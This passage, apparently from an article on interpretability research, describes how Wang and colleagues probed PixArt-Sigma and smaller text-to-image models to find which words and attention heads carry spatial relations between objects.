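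A generator trained on varied captions would probably handle an added "the" better. Wang and colleagues also examined PixArt-Sigma, a pretrained generator that uses T5, but it produced only 8 of 30 object pairs with any real accuracy. Masking words showed that the relation word and the object words both carried spatial information, so this model doesn't rely on the second object word alone. They found a few heads strongly associated with spatial placement, but the evidence for the full two-step process comes from the small models.
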